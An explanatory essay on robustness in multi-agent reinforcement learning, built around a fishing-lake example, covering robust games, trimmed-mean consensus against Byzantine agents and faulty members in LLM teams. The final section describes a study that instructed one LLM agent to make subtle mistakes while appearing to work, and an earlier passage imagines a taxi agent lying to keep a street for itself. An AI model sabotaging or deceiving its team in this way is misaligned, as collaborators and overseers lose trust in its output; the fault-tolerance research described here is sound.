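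The fisher can sometimes use this asymmetry by varying his own catch. Suppose that when he fishes heavily, the stock stays high with probability 0.6 if his partner fishes moderately and 0.1 if his partner fishes heavily. In his heavy months, the probability is then 0.35 with the greedier partner and about 0.46 with the drought, so the two explanations that matched in his moderate months now differ. This test requires him to overfish, and it works only if he knows what form a drought would take, because a drought with a different effect on heavily fished months could also give 0.35.

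Someone who only wants to protect the fisher may not need to know the cause of a disturbance. Shi and colleagues describe each agent as facing an "overall environment" player that controls both the environment and the other agents' policies. They look for policies that still work when the transitions differ from the averaged ones by up to a set distance. By their measure, the drought and the greedier partner are both 0.18 from normal.

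### Partners who do not behave like the weather

All of this treats the partner as a fixed source of heavy and moderate catches. According to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017), single-agent methods are sufficient if the other agents are not learning. Treating the other agents as part of the environment can fail once they learn or react to what an agent does.

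*A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) observes that when partners learn from recent experience, an agent can influence their policies through its own behaviour, and presents a method that takes this influence into account. On the lake, a partner who gradually discovers that heavy catches pay might go from taking moderate catches 95 percent of the time to 50 percent, and the stock's chance of staying high would fall from 0.88 to 0.70. A slowly worsening drought could produce the same decline. The fisher could not have prevented the drought, but he might have prevented the change in his partner by fishing differently earlier on.

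Partners can also react without learning. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Suppose the partner follows it, and the fisher tosses a coin each month to choose between a moderate and a heavy catch. In the months when the fisher is moderate, his partner is moderate half the time, so the stock stays high with probability 0.70, as in the drought. If the fisher stops overfishing altogether, that probability rises to 0.9 from the second month on, whereas in the drought it would stay at 0.70.

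Memory alone does not show that an agent is present. Last month's heavy catch may have left fewer young fish, which lowers this month's odds without any retaliation. A modeller can also add last month's catches to the state, which makes tit-for-tat a fixed rule again, like a rule of the lake. So whether a reactive partner can be modelled as part of the environment depends partly on what the state includes.

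Coordination causes a different problem. Suppose both fishers follow a harbour bulletin that calls for moderate fishing in half of the months, chosen at random, and heavy fishing in the rest. When one fisher fishes moderately, his partner does too, so the stock stays high with probability 0.9. If he then ignores the bulletin and fishes moderately every month while his partner still follows it, that probability drops to 0.70, although neither the lake nor the partner has changed. The average in Shi and colleagues' formula accounts for coordination by weighting the others' actions according to how often they accompany the agent's own. But those weights describe the past arrangement and are no longer reliable once the agent leaves it.

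The greedy partner and the drought differ most clearly in how much sanctions can help. If a fine makes the greedy partner moderate 95 percent of the time instead of 50, the stock's chance of staying high returns from 0.70 to 0.88. In the drought he is already moderate 95 percent of the time, so even perfect restraint would raise that chance only from 0.70 to 0.716. Tarui, Mason and colleagues (2006), in *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions*, find that the prospect of a severe punishment phase can support cooperation even when the users of a shared resource cannot see one another's actions. Such a threat works because the users care about what will happen to them.

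*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of responsiveness to define an agent, roughly as something that would change its policy if its actions began to have different effects. Suppose buyers stop paying for large catches. A greedy partner would cut back, but a partner whose winch jams in half of the months would go on landing too much. By this definition, the boat with the faulty winch is not an agent and is grouped with the weather, even though it is a member of the fleet. This grouping fits the mathematical model, since a boat that fails at a fixed rate is the case in which the averaging argument holds.

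*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues' method for identifying agents relies on "mechanism" variables, which stand for the rules behind the ordinary variables, without saying what makes a variable a mechanism. It points out that a modeller can write essentially the same causal model with or without these variables, and that the method finds an agent in only one version.

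### An observer who sees every catch

A harbour master who records both catches doesn't have to average over the partner's policy. Lowe and colleagues show that the same principle applies in training, where the probability of the next state no longer depends on the agents' policies once all their actions are known. In their learning method, each agent has a critic, a component that estimates future reward and has access to everyone's actions during training. Each finished policy uses only its own agent's observations.

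The harbour master can use the same fact to separate the two explanations for 0.70. The table shows what he should expect over 100 months that begin with a high stock and in which the fisher himself is moderate.

| Cause | Partner's moderate months | Stock stays high | Partner's heavy months | Stock stays high | Total high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedier partner | 50 | 45 | 50 | 25 | 70 |
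| Drought | 95 | 68 | 5 | 2 | 70 |

A greedier partner fishes moderately in far fewer months, but the stock still stays high in nine out of ten of those months. In a drought, the partner's habits don't change, but the lake does worse after the same catches.

This depends on a complete record. If a poacher fishes at night, the log omits his catches, and the stock falls more often than the recorded catches can explain. The harbour master would conclude that the lake had changed. He would be right to call the disturbance external, because the poacher is not on his list of boats, but waiting for rain would not stop the poaching.

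### Noisy observations

Observation noise is not clearly external or internal. The rule that links the true state to what each agent observes is part of the game, so a change to it looks external. But noise in an agent's observations affects the stock only through that agent's actions, which makes it look internal.

Suppose the partner's sonar shows either "normal" or "abundant", and he fishes heavily only when it shows "abundant". When the stock is high but not abundant, the sonar wrongly shows "abundant" 5 percent of the time, so he fishes moderately 95 percent of the time. Murky water then raises the error rate to 50 percent, so he fishes moderately only half the time and the stock stays high with probability 0.70. His rule for responding to a reading hasn't changed, and neither has the way the stock responds to catches. But the harbour master's log would match the "greedier partner" row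 exactly. To see that the partner hadn't become greedier, the harbour master would also need a record of the sonar readings.

Noise in the fisher's own sonar can look like the drought even when nothing has happened to the fish. If the sonar never reads a low stock as high but reads a high stock as low 20.5 percent of the time, a high reading is followed by another with probability 0.88 × 0.795, or 0.70.

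As with the broken communication link, the label depends on the source of the disturbance. Murky water is an external disturbance, a member's broken sonar is an agent failure, and deliberate jamming by a member is manipulation.

Keren and colleagues do not include observation noise in their three types. Li and colleagues treat it as a separate class from disturbed actions and disturbed environments, and apply it either to all agents or to only one. This separation is useful in practice because, in their experiments, policies that withstand noise in every agent's actions may still fail when only one agent's observations are noisy.

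## Disturbances from the environment and the methods that protect against them

A drought hits all five fishers in the same month, whereas a jammed scale or a greedy colleague starts with one of them. Spare agents are therefore of little use against a drought. A spare sixth boat can replace one that breaks down, but sending it out on a shrunken lake only empties the lake sooner. A drought also doesn't react to countermeasures, so the fishers can announce their plans without making them less effective.

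Some environmental disturbances are more local. A blocked road stops the first taxi that reaches it, which leaves time to warn the others.

### Shocks, shifts and noise

Disturbances from the environment also differ in how long they last. Suppose again that five fishers each land 10 tons a month from a full lake.

A shock happens once, like the drought that killed 40 tons of fish, and a month of restraint makes up for it.

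A shift is a lasting disturbance. Suppose warmer water permanently slows breeding, so that the remaining stock multiplies by 1.6 each month instead of 2. If the fishers keep landing 50 tons in total, the lake holds 80 tons after one month and 48 after two, and the third catch empties it. Catching less for one month only postpones this. The fishers need to reduce their total limit to 37.5 tons a month, because the remaining 62.5 tons then grow back to 100.

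Noise is a recurring disturbance. Suppose the fish stock multiplies by 1.8 and 2.2 in alternate months. The average is still 2, but a fixed catch of 50 tons empties the lake in the fifth month, because any shortfall in the remaining stock roughly doubles by the next month. Adjusting the catch to the stock works better. If the fishers always leave 50 tons and take the rest, they land 40 and 50 tons in alternate months and the fish stock survives.

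One bad month isn't enough to tell which of these has happened. If 50 tons grow to only 80, the cause may be a single die-off of 20 tons, permanently slower breeding or ordinary bad luck. Designers of learned policies often avoid having to identify the cause by preparing the policies for a range of environments.

### Planning for the worst environment

A robust Markov game is a Markov game in which the transition rule can be anything within an uncertainty set, and each agent judges a joint policy by its own worst result over that set. For a team with a shared reward, the aim is

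max over π of [ min over P in U of V(π, P) ],

where π is the joint policy, P is a transition rule, U is the uncertainty set and V is the expected total reward. The inner minimum finds the worst environment for each joint policy, and the outer maximum picks the joint policy whose worst result is best.

Agents with separate rewards may not agree on a best joint policy. *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2024) therefore looks for equilibria. In a robust Nash equilibrium, no agent can improve its own worst case by changing its policy alone. Each agent can have its own uncertainty set, so one fisher can plan for worse droughts than her neighbour does. A game with n agents becomes a game with 2n players, because each agent faces a "natural adversary" that picks the worst transitions for it. The resulting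 policies are cautious because they treat changes in the weather as if an opponent had chosen them.

The set contains every transition rule whose probabilities lie within a chosen distance, the radius, of the expected ones. Shi and colleagues use total variation distance, the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. If a high stock is expected to stay high with probability 0.9, a radius of 0.1 allows any probability from 0.8 to 1. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) also allows probability to move to states that the expected rule never reaches. A radius of 0.1 then covers a 10 percent monthly chance of a drought that never occurred in the simulator.

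Shi and colleagues use a game between a fisher and a police officer to show why this matters. In each round, legal fishing costs the fisher 1 point. Illegal fishing costs him 20 points if he is punished and nothing if he isn't, and he loses his licence at the hundredth punishment. In city A the chance of punishment is 4.9 percent, so illegal fishing costs him 0.98 points on average, slightly less than legal fishing. In city B the chance is 5.1 percent, so illegal fishing costs 1.02 points on average and he fishes legally. In the ordinary equilibrium, the fisher in city A eventually loses his licence and the one in city B is never punished.

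Now suppose both players allow for an error of 0.5 percentage points in that chance. The worst-case cost of illegal fishing rises to 1.08 points in city A and 1.12 in city B, so the fisher stays legal in both. If 4.9 percent was right after all, this caution costs him 0.02 points a round. An allowance below 0.1 percentage points would not have changed his choice in city A. (The example is artificial, since the chance of punishment is the same whether or not the officer patrols.)

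### How large the uncertainty set should be

Suppose the fishers on the lake know only that breeding will not fall below a certain rate, and choose how much stock to leave to maximize their worst long-run catch. A larger uncertainty set then means a smaller catch in normal times.

| Slowest breeding they plan for | Stock they leave | Total monthly catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stock multiplies by 2 | 50 tons | 50 tons |
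| Stock multiplies by 1.6 | 62.5 tons | 37.5 tons |
| Stock multiplies by 1.25 | 80 tons | 20 tons |

If breeding stays normal, the group that planned for a factor of 1.25 gives up 30 tons every month, much like an insurance premium.

A small uncertainty set sacrifices less performance but may not cover the disturbance that occurs. Fishers who planned for a growth factor of 1.6 and fixed their catch at 37.5 tons a month would empty the lake in the fourth month if the factor were 1.25. Shi and colleagues criticise an earlier method by Ma and colleagues because its guarantee holds only for very small sets. The limit they quote would cap the radius at about 0.08 in a twelve-month run, which is too small to cover the drought in the two-state lake, where the chance of a high stock fell by 0.18.

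A very large set can even encourage overfishing. Suppose the stock is high and two months remain. If the fishers hold back, they land 40 tons now and the stock stays high with probability 0.9. If they fish heavily, they land 60 tons now and it stays high with probability 0.1. In the final month they land 60 tons from a high stock and 20 from a low one. The expected total is 96 tons for holding back and 84 for fishing heavily.

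With a radius of 0.1, the worst-case total is 92 tons for holding back and 80 tons for fishing heavily, so holding back is still better. With a radius of 0.5, the total for holding back drops to 76 tons while the total for fishing heavily stays at 80, so fishing heavily is better. Fishers who assume that the stock will probably crash anyway have little reason to spare it, so designers can't get restraint simply by enlarging the uncertainty set.

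### The cost of adding agents

A planner who doesn't know the transition rule has to estimate it from simulated samples. The algorithm of Shi and colleagues samples every state with every combination of actions, then works backwards from the last step, finding an equilibrium for each state. If each fisher has ten possible catches, five fishers have 100,000 combinations and ten fishers have 10 billion. Researchers call this growth the curse of multiagency.

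Wang avoids it by having simulated players repeatedly play each state's one-step game and sampling only the combinations of actions they choose. The number of samples then depends on the largest number of actions available to any one agent, which is ten here, but it rises faster with the length of the run and the precision required. For a twelve-month run with a radius of 0.1 and an error of at most one month's maximum reward, Wang's bound is lower than the older one when there are seven or more fishers, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The method also finds a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which a coordinator recommends actions and no agent gains by ignoring the recommendations.

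Shi and colleagues had already removed this growth in their later *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* by centring the uncertainty set on the averaged transitions (T in the two-fisher example) instead of on the transitions for each combination of actions. This also changes which disturbances the policy covers.

In an example based on Wang's, a fisher's partner tosses a coin each month to decide whether to fish moderately or heavily. The stock is certain to stay high if he fishes moderately and certain to fall if he fishes heavily. The radius is 0.5.

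With a separate set for each combination of actions, the worst chance of a high stock is 0.5 after a moderate catch and 0 after a heavy one, or 0.25 on average. With one set around the average, the expected chance is 0.5 and the worst is 0. The fisher would also face a chance of 0 if his partner always fished heavily, so the single set covers this internal disturbance as well as changes to the lake. The separate sets, which are standard, cover only changes to the lake, since they are based on the partner continuing to toss his coin.

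Many of these guarantees apply to games with few states and a simulator that can start from any of them. Other papers relax these conditions. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) presents a method that learns by interacting with the environment, and *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) extends this approach to games too large for a table of states. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) covers teams whose members each see only part of the state.

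### Training on varied environments

Domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings during training, is a simpler way to prepare for a range of environments. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) explains that this optimises the average result over the range instead of the worst one, so it can produce less cautious policies.

Suppose the fishers think breeding factors of 2 and 1.6 are equally likely. If they leave 50 tons each month, they catch 50 tons in the normal lake and 30 in the slow one, or 40 on average. If they leave 62.5 tons, they catch 37.5 in either. Training on the average favours leaving 50 tons, and planning for the worst case favours leaving 62.5. The two methods agree only if more than 62.5 percent of the training runs use the slow lake, so how cautious the policy is depends on how often the trainer chooses to simulate each lake.

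The evidence for the less cautious approach is partly theoretical. For linear control systems, *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) proves that randomised training improves with more data at the best possible rate if the trainer samples the environments well. It conjectures that worst-case design improves more slowly because it is so conservative. But worst-case design has theoretical guarantees that randomised training largely lacks, according to *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026).

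*GzDRL* (2026) measured the benefit for a single drone balancing a pendulum. During training, the researchers varied the drone's mass, inertia and motor response by up to 10 percent every ten episodes. Over 1,000 test episodes with varied settings, the policy trained this way earned an average reward of 643, compared with 440 for a policy trained with fixed settings. It earned slightly less during training, 398 compared with 428. The test apparently used the same 10 percent range, so it does not show how the policy would handle a drone that is 30 percent heavier.

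*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also applies the method, in this case to multi-agent drone racing. Training varied the drones' thrust, drag and inertia by 10 percent and their mass by 5 percent, and added delays of up to 40 milliseconds. The policies then flew real drones without further training. Thrust and mass are properties of the drones, but a Markov game includes them in the transition rule, so this training treats a weak motor much like a headwind. None of these variations changes the other drones' policies.

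Here too, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy trained on a very wide range of conditions may act conservatively even on the normal robot. It recommends measuring the real system first, varying only what remains uncertain, and then testing the policy on settings not used in training.

### Groups that share surprises

Agents can also adapt after the environment has changed. Shraga, Azran and colleagues (2025), in *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent RL*, tested whether groups that communicate adapt better. They call a group C_K-resilient if

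U(M′) ≥ C_K × U(M)

for every environment M′ within distance K of the original environment M, where U is the group's total reward. A group with C_K = 0.6 keeps at least 60 percent of its reward in each of those environments.

Their experiments use a weaker version, the average over randomly chosen environments within distance K, which means a group can score well but still do badly in a few of them. They also average the reward over the training that follows the change, so the score combines the initial loss with the later recovery, which Li and colleagues would measure separately.

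Keren and colleagues illustrate the idea with a taxi fleet in the 2022 version of the study. The operator tells the taxis to broadcast only experiences with unexpected outcomes, so they don't overload the channel. A taxi broadcasts the failed attempt when it finds its usual street blocked, and it also reports when a normally busy street is empty. The others can then change their routes without discovering the same thing themselves.

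Shraga and colleagues measure surprise as the gap between the reward an agent received and the reward it expected, divided by the reward it received. They compared groups without communication with groups using four protocols:

- **Mandatory broadcast:** each agent sends its most surprising experiences, which go straight into the others' replay buffers, the stores of past experience from which they learn.
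- **Self-centric messages:** agents send symbols with no fixed meaning, and learn to choose those that would have reduced their own surprise.
- **Global-centric messages:** agents learn to choose symbols that would have reduced the whole group's surprise.
- **Social influence:** agents send the messages that most affect what the others do next.

The groups learned in three simulated environments. In Cleanup, seven agents pick apples that regrow only if some of them clean a river. In Harvest, apples regrow faster near other apples. In Multi-Taxi, two or three taxis carry passengers around a grid. The researchers then changed the environment by adding walls, moving the river or the starting positions, or removing passengers or apples, up to a total distance of 50, 150 or 200. They repeated each experiment eight times. The table shows the average share of its reward from before the changes that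 each group kept.

| Protocol | Cleanup, K = 50 | Cleanup, K = 200 | Harvest, K = 200 | Multi-Taxi, K = 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No communication | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Mandatory broadcast | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Self-centric | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Global-centric | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Social influence | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

Across all environments and distances, the communicating groups scored higher than the silent ones in 35 of 36 comparisons and tied in the other. The evidence is strongest for large changes in Cleanup, where the global-centric groups kept 0.27 of their reward (standard deviation 0.08) and the silent groups kept 0.06 (standard deviation 0.05). In Multi-Taxi, the corresponding gap is only 0.07, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.17, so it could easily be due to chance.

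Even in the best Cleanup result, the global-centric groups' reward fell from 11.4 to about 3.1, slightly less than the 3.6 that the silent groups earned before the change.

In another experiment, five agents mined iron individually or gold in pairs until new walls blocked their way. Again, groups that shared their most surprising experiences kept more of their reward. Some of the advantage of sharing may come from the extra training data, which would help the agents even if the environment had not changed.

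### High scores for doing little

Shraga and colleagues warn that an inefficient group can appear highly resilient, because the score compares a group only with its own past performance. Suppose one group of fishers catches 5 tons a month, while a second leaves 50 tons in the water and catches the rest. When the breeding factor falls from 2 to 1.6, the first group still catches 5 tons and scores 1. The second group's catch falls from 50 to 30 tons, so it scores only 0.6, even though it still catches six times as much as the first.

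Their alternative definition divides each reward by the best that any group could achieve in the same environment, but this doesn't solve the problem. The best long-run catch falls from 50 to 37.5 tons, so the timid group rises from 10 percent of the best to 13 percent and appears to have improved, while the other group falls from 100 percent to 80. A resilience score should therefore be reported with the reward itself. In the experiments, the communicating groups usually earned more than the silent ones even before the change, so inefficiency doesn't explain their higher resilience scores.

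### When the warning is false

These protocols rely on honest reports, and Shraga and colleagues study only settings without adversaries. A taxi could falsely report that a profitable street is blocked to keep the street to itself. Under mandatory broadcast, the other taxis would add this false experience to their replay buffers as if they had tried the street themselves.

Choosing messages by how surprising they are makes this worse. The protocol should quickly pass on a true report that a reliable street has suddenly closed, since avoiding the street saves the other taxis time. But a liar can send the same report about an open street, and the taxis that then avoid it stop collecting the experiences that would expose the lie.

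The fleet could wait for a second taxi to confirm each report before any taxi changes route. That would prevent a single taxi from misleading the others with false reports, but whenever a road really was blocked, a second taxi would have to get stuck before the others could reroute.

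## Agents that fail or send wrong information

A taxi with a broken camera can report an open street as blocked, just as a lying taxi can, but the faulty taxi gains nothing from the false report. How hard such a failure is to handle depends largely on what the other agents can compare the faulty agent with. The failures on the lake are listed below from easiest to hardest to handle.

| Failure | What the faulty boat does | What exposes it |
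| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping | Sends no report | The missing report |
| Random action | Reports a different random stock each month | Its own earlier reports |
| Consistent wrong values | Reports 100 tons to everyone, every month | The other boats' readings |
| Arbitrary ("Byzantine") behaviour | Reports 60 tons to half the fleet and 100 tons to the rest | Recipients comparing the reports they got |

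A Byzantine agent may do anything. *Event-triggered Approximate Byzantine Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022) points out that it can even send nothing. A method that withstands Byzantine agents therefore also withstands the other three failures. The failures are ordered by how difficult they are to withstand rather than by how much damage they do. For example, a boat that reports random numbers may do less harm than a silent one that was supposed to tow the others home.

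*Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) defines two kinds of misbehaving agent. A "malicious" agent sends the same value to all its neighbours but doesn't compute that value by the agreed rule. A Byzantine agent may also send different values to different neighbours. "Malicious" describes an agent's messages regardless of motive, so the term includes a sonar stuck at 100. Because the definitions allow the worst possible messages, guarantees based on them also cover agents that pursue their own aims.

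The communication channel partly determines which case applies. If the boats report over an open radio channel, everyone hears the same figure, even when a faulty boat sends it. Private calls make Byzantine behaviour possible because a faulty boat can give each recipient a different figure.

### Trimming the extremes

Suppose several boats need to agree on how many tons of fish are in a bay. In the simplest method, each boat repeatedly replaces its estimate with the average of its own and its neighbours' estimates. This works if every boat follows the rule, but a single boat that never changes its value can bring all the others to that value. A faulty sonar that always reads 100 tons can cause this without any intent to deceive.

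LeBlanc and colleagues' remedy is the Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced algorithm, or W-MSR, which trims extreme values before averaging. The designer first chooses F, the number of faulty neighbours a boat should be able to withstand. In each round, every boat then does the following:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. Among the values strictly higher than its own, it discards the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the F lowest of the values strictly below its own.
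3. It averages the remaining values with its own, which it always keeps. The weights may differ, but equal weights are a simple choice.

Suppose F is 1 and a boat with a value of 10 has neighbours at 8, 9, 11, 12 and 100. The boat discards the highest value, 100, and the lowest, 8, then averages the remaining four, including its own, to get 10.5. Averaging all six values would give 25.

The boat has discarded an honest 8 along with the false 100. It still hasn't learned which neighbour is faulty, but the method works without that knowledge. A false value above every honest one could survive the trimming only if F other values at least as high were discarded instead. Those values would also have to be false, so this would require at least F + 1 faulty neighbours. The same reasoning applies to false values below every honest one. So if no honest boat has more than F faulty neighbours, every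 honest boat's new value lies between the lowest and highest values that the honest boats held before.

A less extreme error is harder to remove. If the faulty neighbour sends 11.5 instead of 100, the boat discards the genuine 12, keeps the false 11.5 and gets 10.375. The resulting error is small because the boat would have discarded a false value further from the others.

The guarantee fails if the designer underestimates F. Suppose the neighbour at 12 also breaks and sends 100. With F = 1, the boat discards only one of the two false values and computes 32.5. With F = 2, it gets 10.5 again, but uses only one of its five neighbours' values.

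### An error that every boat shares

Now suppose that drifting weed, which the sonars mistake for fish, adds 5 tons to every honest reading. The boat's own value becomes 15, and its neighbours send 13, 14, 16, 17 and the same 100 as before. The boat discards 100 and 13 and averages the rest to get 15.5. This removes the internal disturbance, but the full 5-ton error from the external one remains in the average. A larger F would not help because all the honest readings share the error, as they did after the faulty sonar update.

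Trimming can even hide such an error. Suppose the neighbour that originally read 8 has a better sonar that weed does not affect, so it still reads 8. The values are now 8, 14, 15, 16, 17 and 100. The boat discards 8 and 100 and again gets 15.5, but it has lost the only reading that the weed did not affect. A fleet that keeps one sonar of a different make to catch shared errors must therefore also check the values it discards.

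### When the network is too sparse

Staying within the honest range doesn't guarantee that the boats will agree. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight agents in two groups of four. Each agent receives values from the three others in its own group and two in the other group. Suppose one group of boats starts at 60 tons, the other at 100, and F is 2. Every boat discards the two values it receives from the other group, so no boat ever changes its value, even though none is faulty.

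This network is well connected by the usual standard, since at least five boats would have to vanish before it could split apart. That is enough to withstand two faulty agents if the others know the layout of the network and can use it. Boats that trim know only what their direct neighbours send, so they need a different property, which LeBlanc and colleagues call robustness. (It describes the network's links, not performance during a disturbance.)

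A network is r-robust if, for any two non-empty, non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with at least r neighbours outside it. A boat can discard F outside values on the high side, so it needs F + 1 outside neighbours on that side to be sure that one value gets through. In the eight-boat network, each boat has only two such neighbours, so with F = 2 neither value gets through.

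But the boat that links its group to the outside may be faulty. A stricter property, (r, s)-robustness, guards against this. It requires that, for any two such groups, either every member of one group has at least r neighbours outside it, or at least s agents across the two groups each have at least r neighbours outside their own group. With s = F + 1, at least one of those s agents is honest.

| Faulty agents | Network that W-MSR needs |
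| --- | --- |
| At most F in the whole network, each sending everyone the same value | (F + 1, F + 1)-robust, both necessary and sufficient |
| At most F among any honest agent's neighbours, each sending everyone the same value | (2F + 1)-robust is sufficient, (F + 1)-robust is necessary |
| At most F by either count, free to send different values | The honest agents' own network must be (F + 1)-robust, both necessary and sufficient |

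By these conditions, five boats that all hear one another can withstand two faulty boats that send everyone the same figure, but only one that is Byzantine. Suppose F is 2, boat A reads 60 tons, and boats B and C read 100. The two faulty boats tell A 60 and tell B and C 100. A receives two values above its own and discards both. B and C each receive one value below their own, A's 60, and discard it. The three honest boats therefore keep their original values and never agree. If the faulty boats had to send everyone the same figure, they couldn't match A's value and B and C's value at the same time. When both report 60, for example, B receives three values of 60, discards two, and moves down to about 87. Moving the reports to an open radio channel, where every boat hears the same figure, would therefore help this fleet as much as repairing one of the faulty boats.

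Guarding against faults can make agents discard good information even when no agent is faulty. A boat with F = 1 and only two neighbours, one above its own value and one below, discards both values and keeps its own. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) describes robots in this position, which may never agree even though all of them cooperate. Setting F to 0 turns the rule back into plain averaging.

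LeBlanc and colleagues had no efficient way to check a network's robustness, which requires comparing every pair of groups, but they show how to build a robust network. A new agent preserves (r, s)-robustness if it listens to at least r + s − 1 existing ones, so a fleet that must withstand one consistently wrong boat can start small and add boats that each listen to three existing ones. Yuan and Ishii (2022), in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication*, find that agents can manage with fewer links if they also receive values relayed from their neighbours' neighbours.

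LeBlanc and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated network of 14 agents, whose best-connected member was faulty. With plain averaging, that agent prevented agreement and pushed the others outside the range of their starting values. With trimming, the others agreed on a value inside the range, even when the simulation cut about half of the links in nine of every ten rounds. The faulty agent could still influence where in the range they settled.

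### Learning which partner to trust

Trimming works on numbers that an agent can sort. Agents with learned policies have a broader problem, because a faulty partner takes actions as well as sending information, and the right response may be to stop relying on that partner altogether.

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) models faulty agents using a Bayesian game, in which players have hidden types. Each agent is either cooperative or faulty, and these types are assigned at random at the start of a run. An adversary replaces a faulty agent's chosen actions with its own. The other agents don't see the types, so each keeps a belief about which partners are faulty and updates it from what it observes.

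Suppose a fisher and his partner pull a net together with two boats. The fisher gets 20 tons from a joint haul if his partner's winch holds and nothing if it fails. Fishing alone gets him 12 tons. A sound winch fails in 5 percent of hauls and a faulty one in half of them, so a joint haul yields him an average of 19 tons if the winch is sound and 10 if it is faulty. He initially believes there is a 10 percent chance that the winch is faulty.

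| What has happened | Belief that the winch is faulty | Expected joint haul |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 10% | 18.1 tons |
| One failed haul | 53% | 14.3 tons |
| Two failed hauls in a row | 92% | 10.7 tons |

He should stay with his partner after one failure and fish alone after two. A rule based only on the original 10 percent would keep him in the partnership permanently.

Li, Guo and colleagues express this as a difference between two objectives. Earlier methods, in their account, look for the joint policy π that achieves

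max over π of E over p(θ) of [ min over π̂ of V_θ(s) ],

where θ says which agents are faulty, p(θ) is the probability of that before the run, π̂ is the faulty agent's policy and V is the expected total reward from state s. The minimum means that a faulty agent does the most damaging thing it can, which is harsher than a winch that fails half the time. Their own method replaces p(θ) with p(θ | H), the probability given the history H that an agent has observed. They prove that as time goes to infinity, the belief converges to the truth and the resulting policy does at least as well as the older kind against the worst adversary. This doesn't guarantee an advantage early in a run, when the belief may still be wrong.

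A deployed agent can't update its belief about the other agents' types exactly, because it doesn't know how they choose their actions. A neural network therefore estimates the belief from the agent's history. The network learns from the true types, which are available during training. The simulated adversary learns faster than the cooperative agents, so these agents practise against an adversary that has nearly adapted to their current policy.

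The researchers tested the method, EIR-MAPPO, on a simple matrix game, a foraging task and a StarCraft II battle in which four soldiers, one of them faulty, fight three enemies. Under worst-case attack it did about as well as an ideal version that knew the true types, which suggests that the estimated beliefs were good enough to act on. Averaged over several kinds of attack, it beat the other methods by about 6 percent in the first two tasks and 25 percent in StarCraft.

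In the recorded battles, beliefs helped soldiers coordinate when one of them was faulty. With one of the older methods, a faulty soldier walked away from the fight and two others followed it, leaving the last one to face three enemies. A version without beliefs did better, but when the faulty soldier advanced, two wounded soldiers fell back as if help had come and exposed a weaker one. With beliefs, the wounded soldiers retreated while a healthy one shielded them, and the group concentrated its fire.

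These tests involve one agent that is faulty for the whole run. They don't cover a fault that starts partway through, such as a winch that breaks in mid-season, when a long record of good hauls would slow the fisher's reaction. Li, Guo and colleagues consider it straightforward to extend the work to several faulty agents and intermittent faults, but they did not test either case.

Reports conflict on whether the method withstands observation noise. Li, Guo and colleagues report that it does, even without such noise in training. They reason that noisy observations do harm only by changing an agent's actions, and that the method prepares for changed actions. In a later study of robustness and resilience, which shares several authors with the first, Li and colleagues state that these policies "remain vulnerable to observation uncertainties". They cite the 2023 paper for this claim and give no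 figures of their own with it.

Both statements could be true in different situations. The 2023 tests added noise to one agent at a time, so its partners could still see clearly and work around it. Noise that reaches every agent would also distort the histories they use to form beliefs, and a fisher in fog may mistake a sound partner for a faulty one. The method protects against a single noisy partner, but that is no evidence that it would work with fog over the whole lake.

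### One faulty member in a team of language models

Language models that work in teams exchange text, which they can't sort and trim, so they have to judge each message by its content. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested whether a team's structure affects how well it does this. They ran six existing systems on GPT-3.5 (2022) and GPT-4o (2024), with one faulty agent at a time. The tasks were programming, mathematics, translation and judging text quality.

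They produced faults either by rewriting an agent's instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes while appearing to do its job, or by altering the messages it sent. The second method by default put errors into a fifth of the lines in each message.

| Structure | How messages flow | Average drop in performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical | A higher-level agent directs or judges others, who also talk to one another | 5.5% |
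| Flat | All agents talk to one another as equals | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical result to the top agent, which can compare several versions of an answer. Trimming also relies on comparing several versions. In a linear team, each agent sees only the previous agent's version.

The ranking was the same for both models and both kinds of fault, but the sizes of the gaps are less certain. The paper's conclusion gives drops of 12.1 and 9.2 percent for the hierarchical structure, not 5.5. Each structure is represented by only two systems, and the systems differ in many ways besides structure. One linear system and one flat system did only programming, where faults did the most damage, so the mix of tasks may explain part of the hierarchical advantage.

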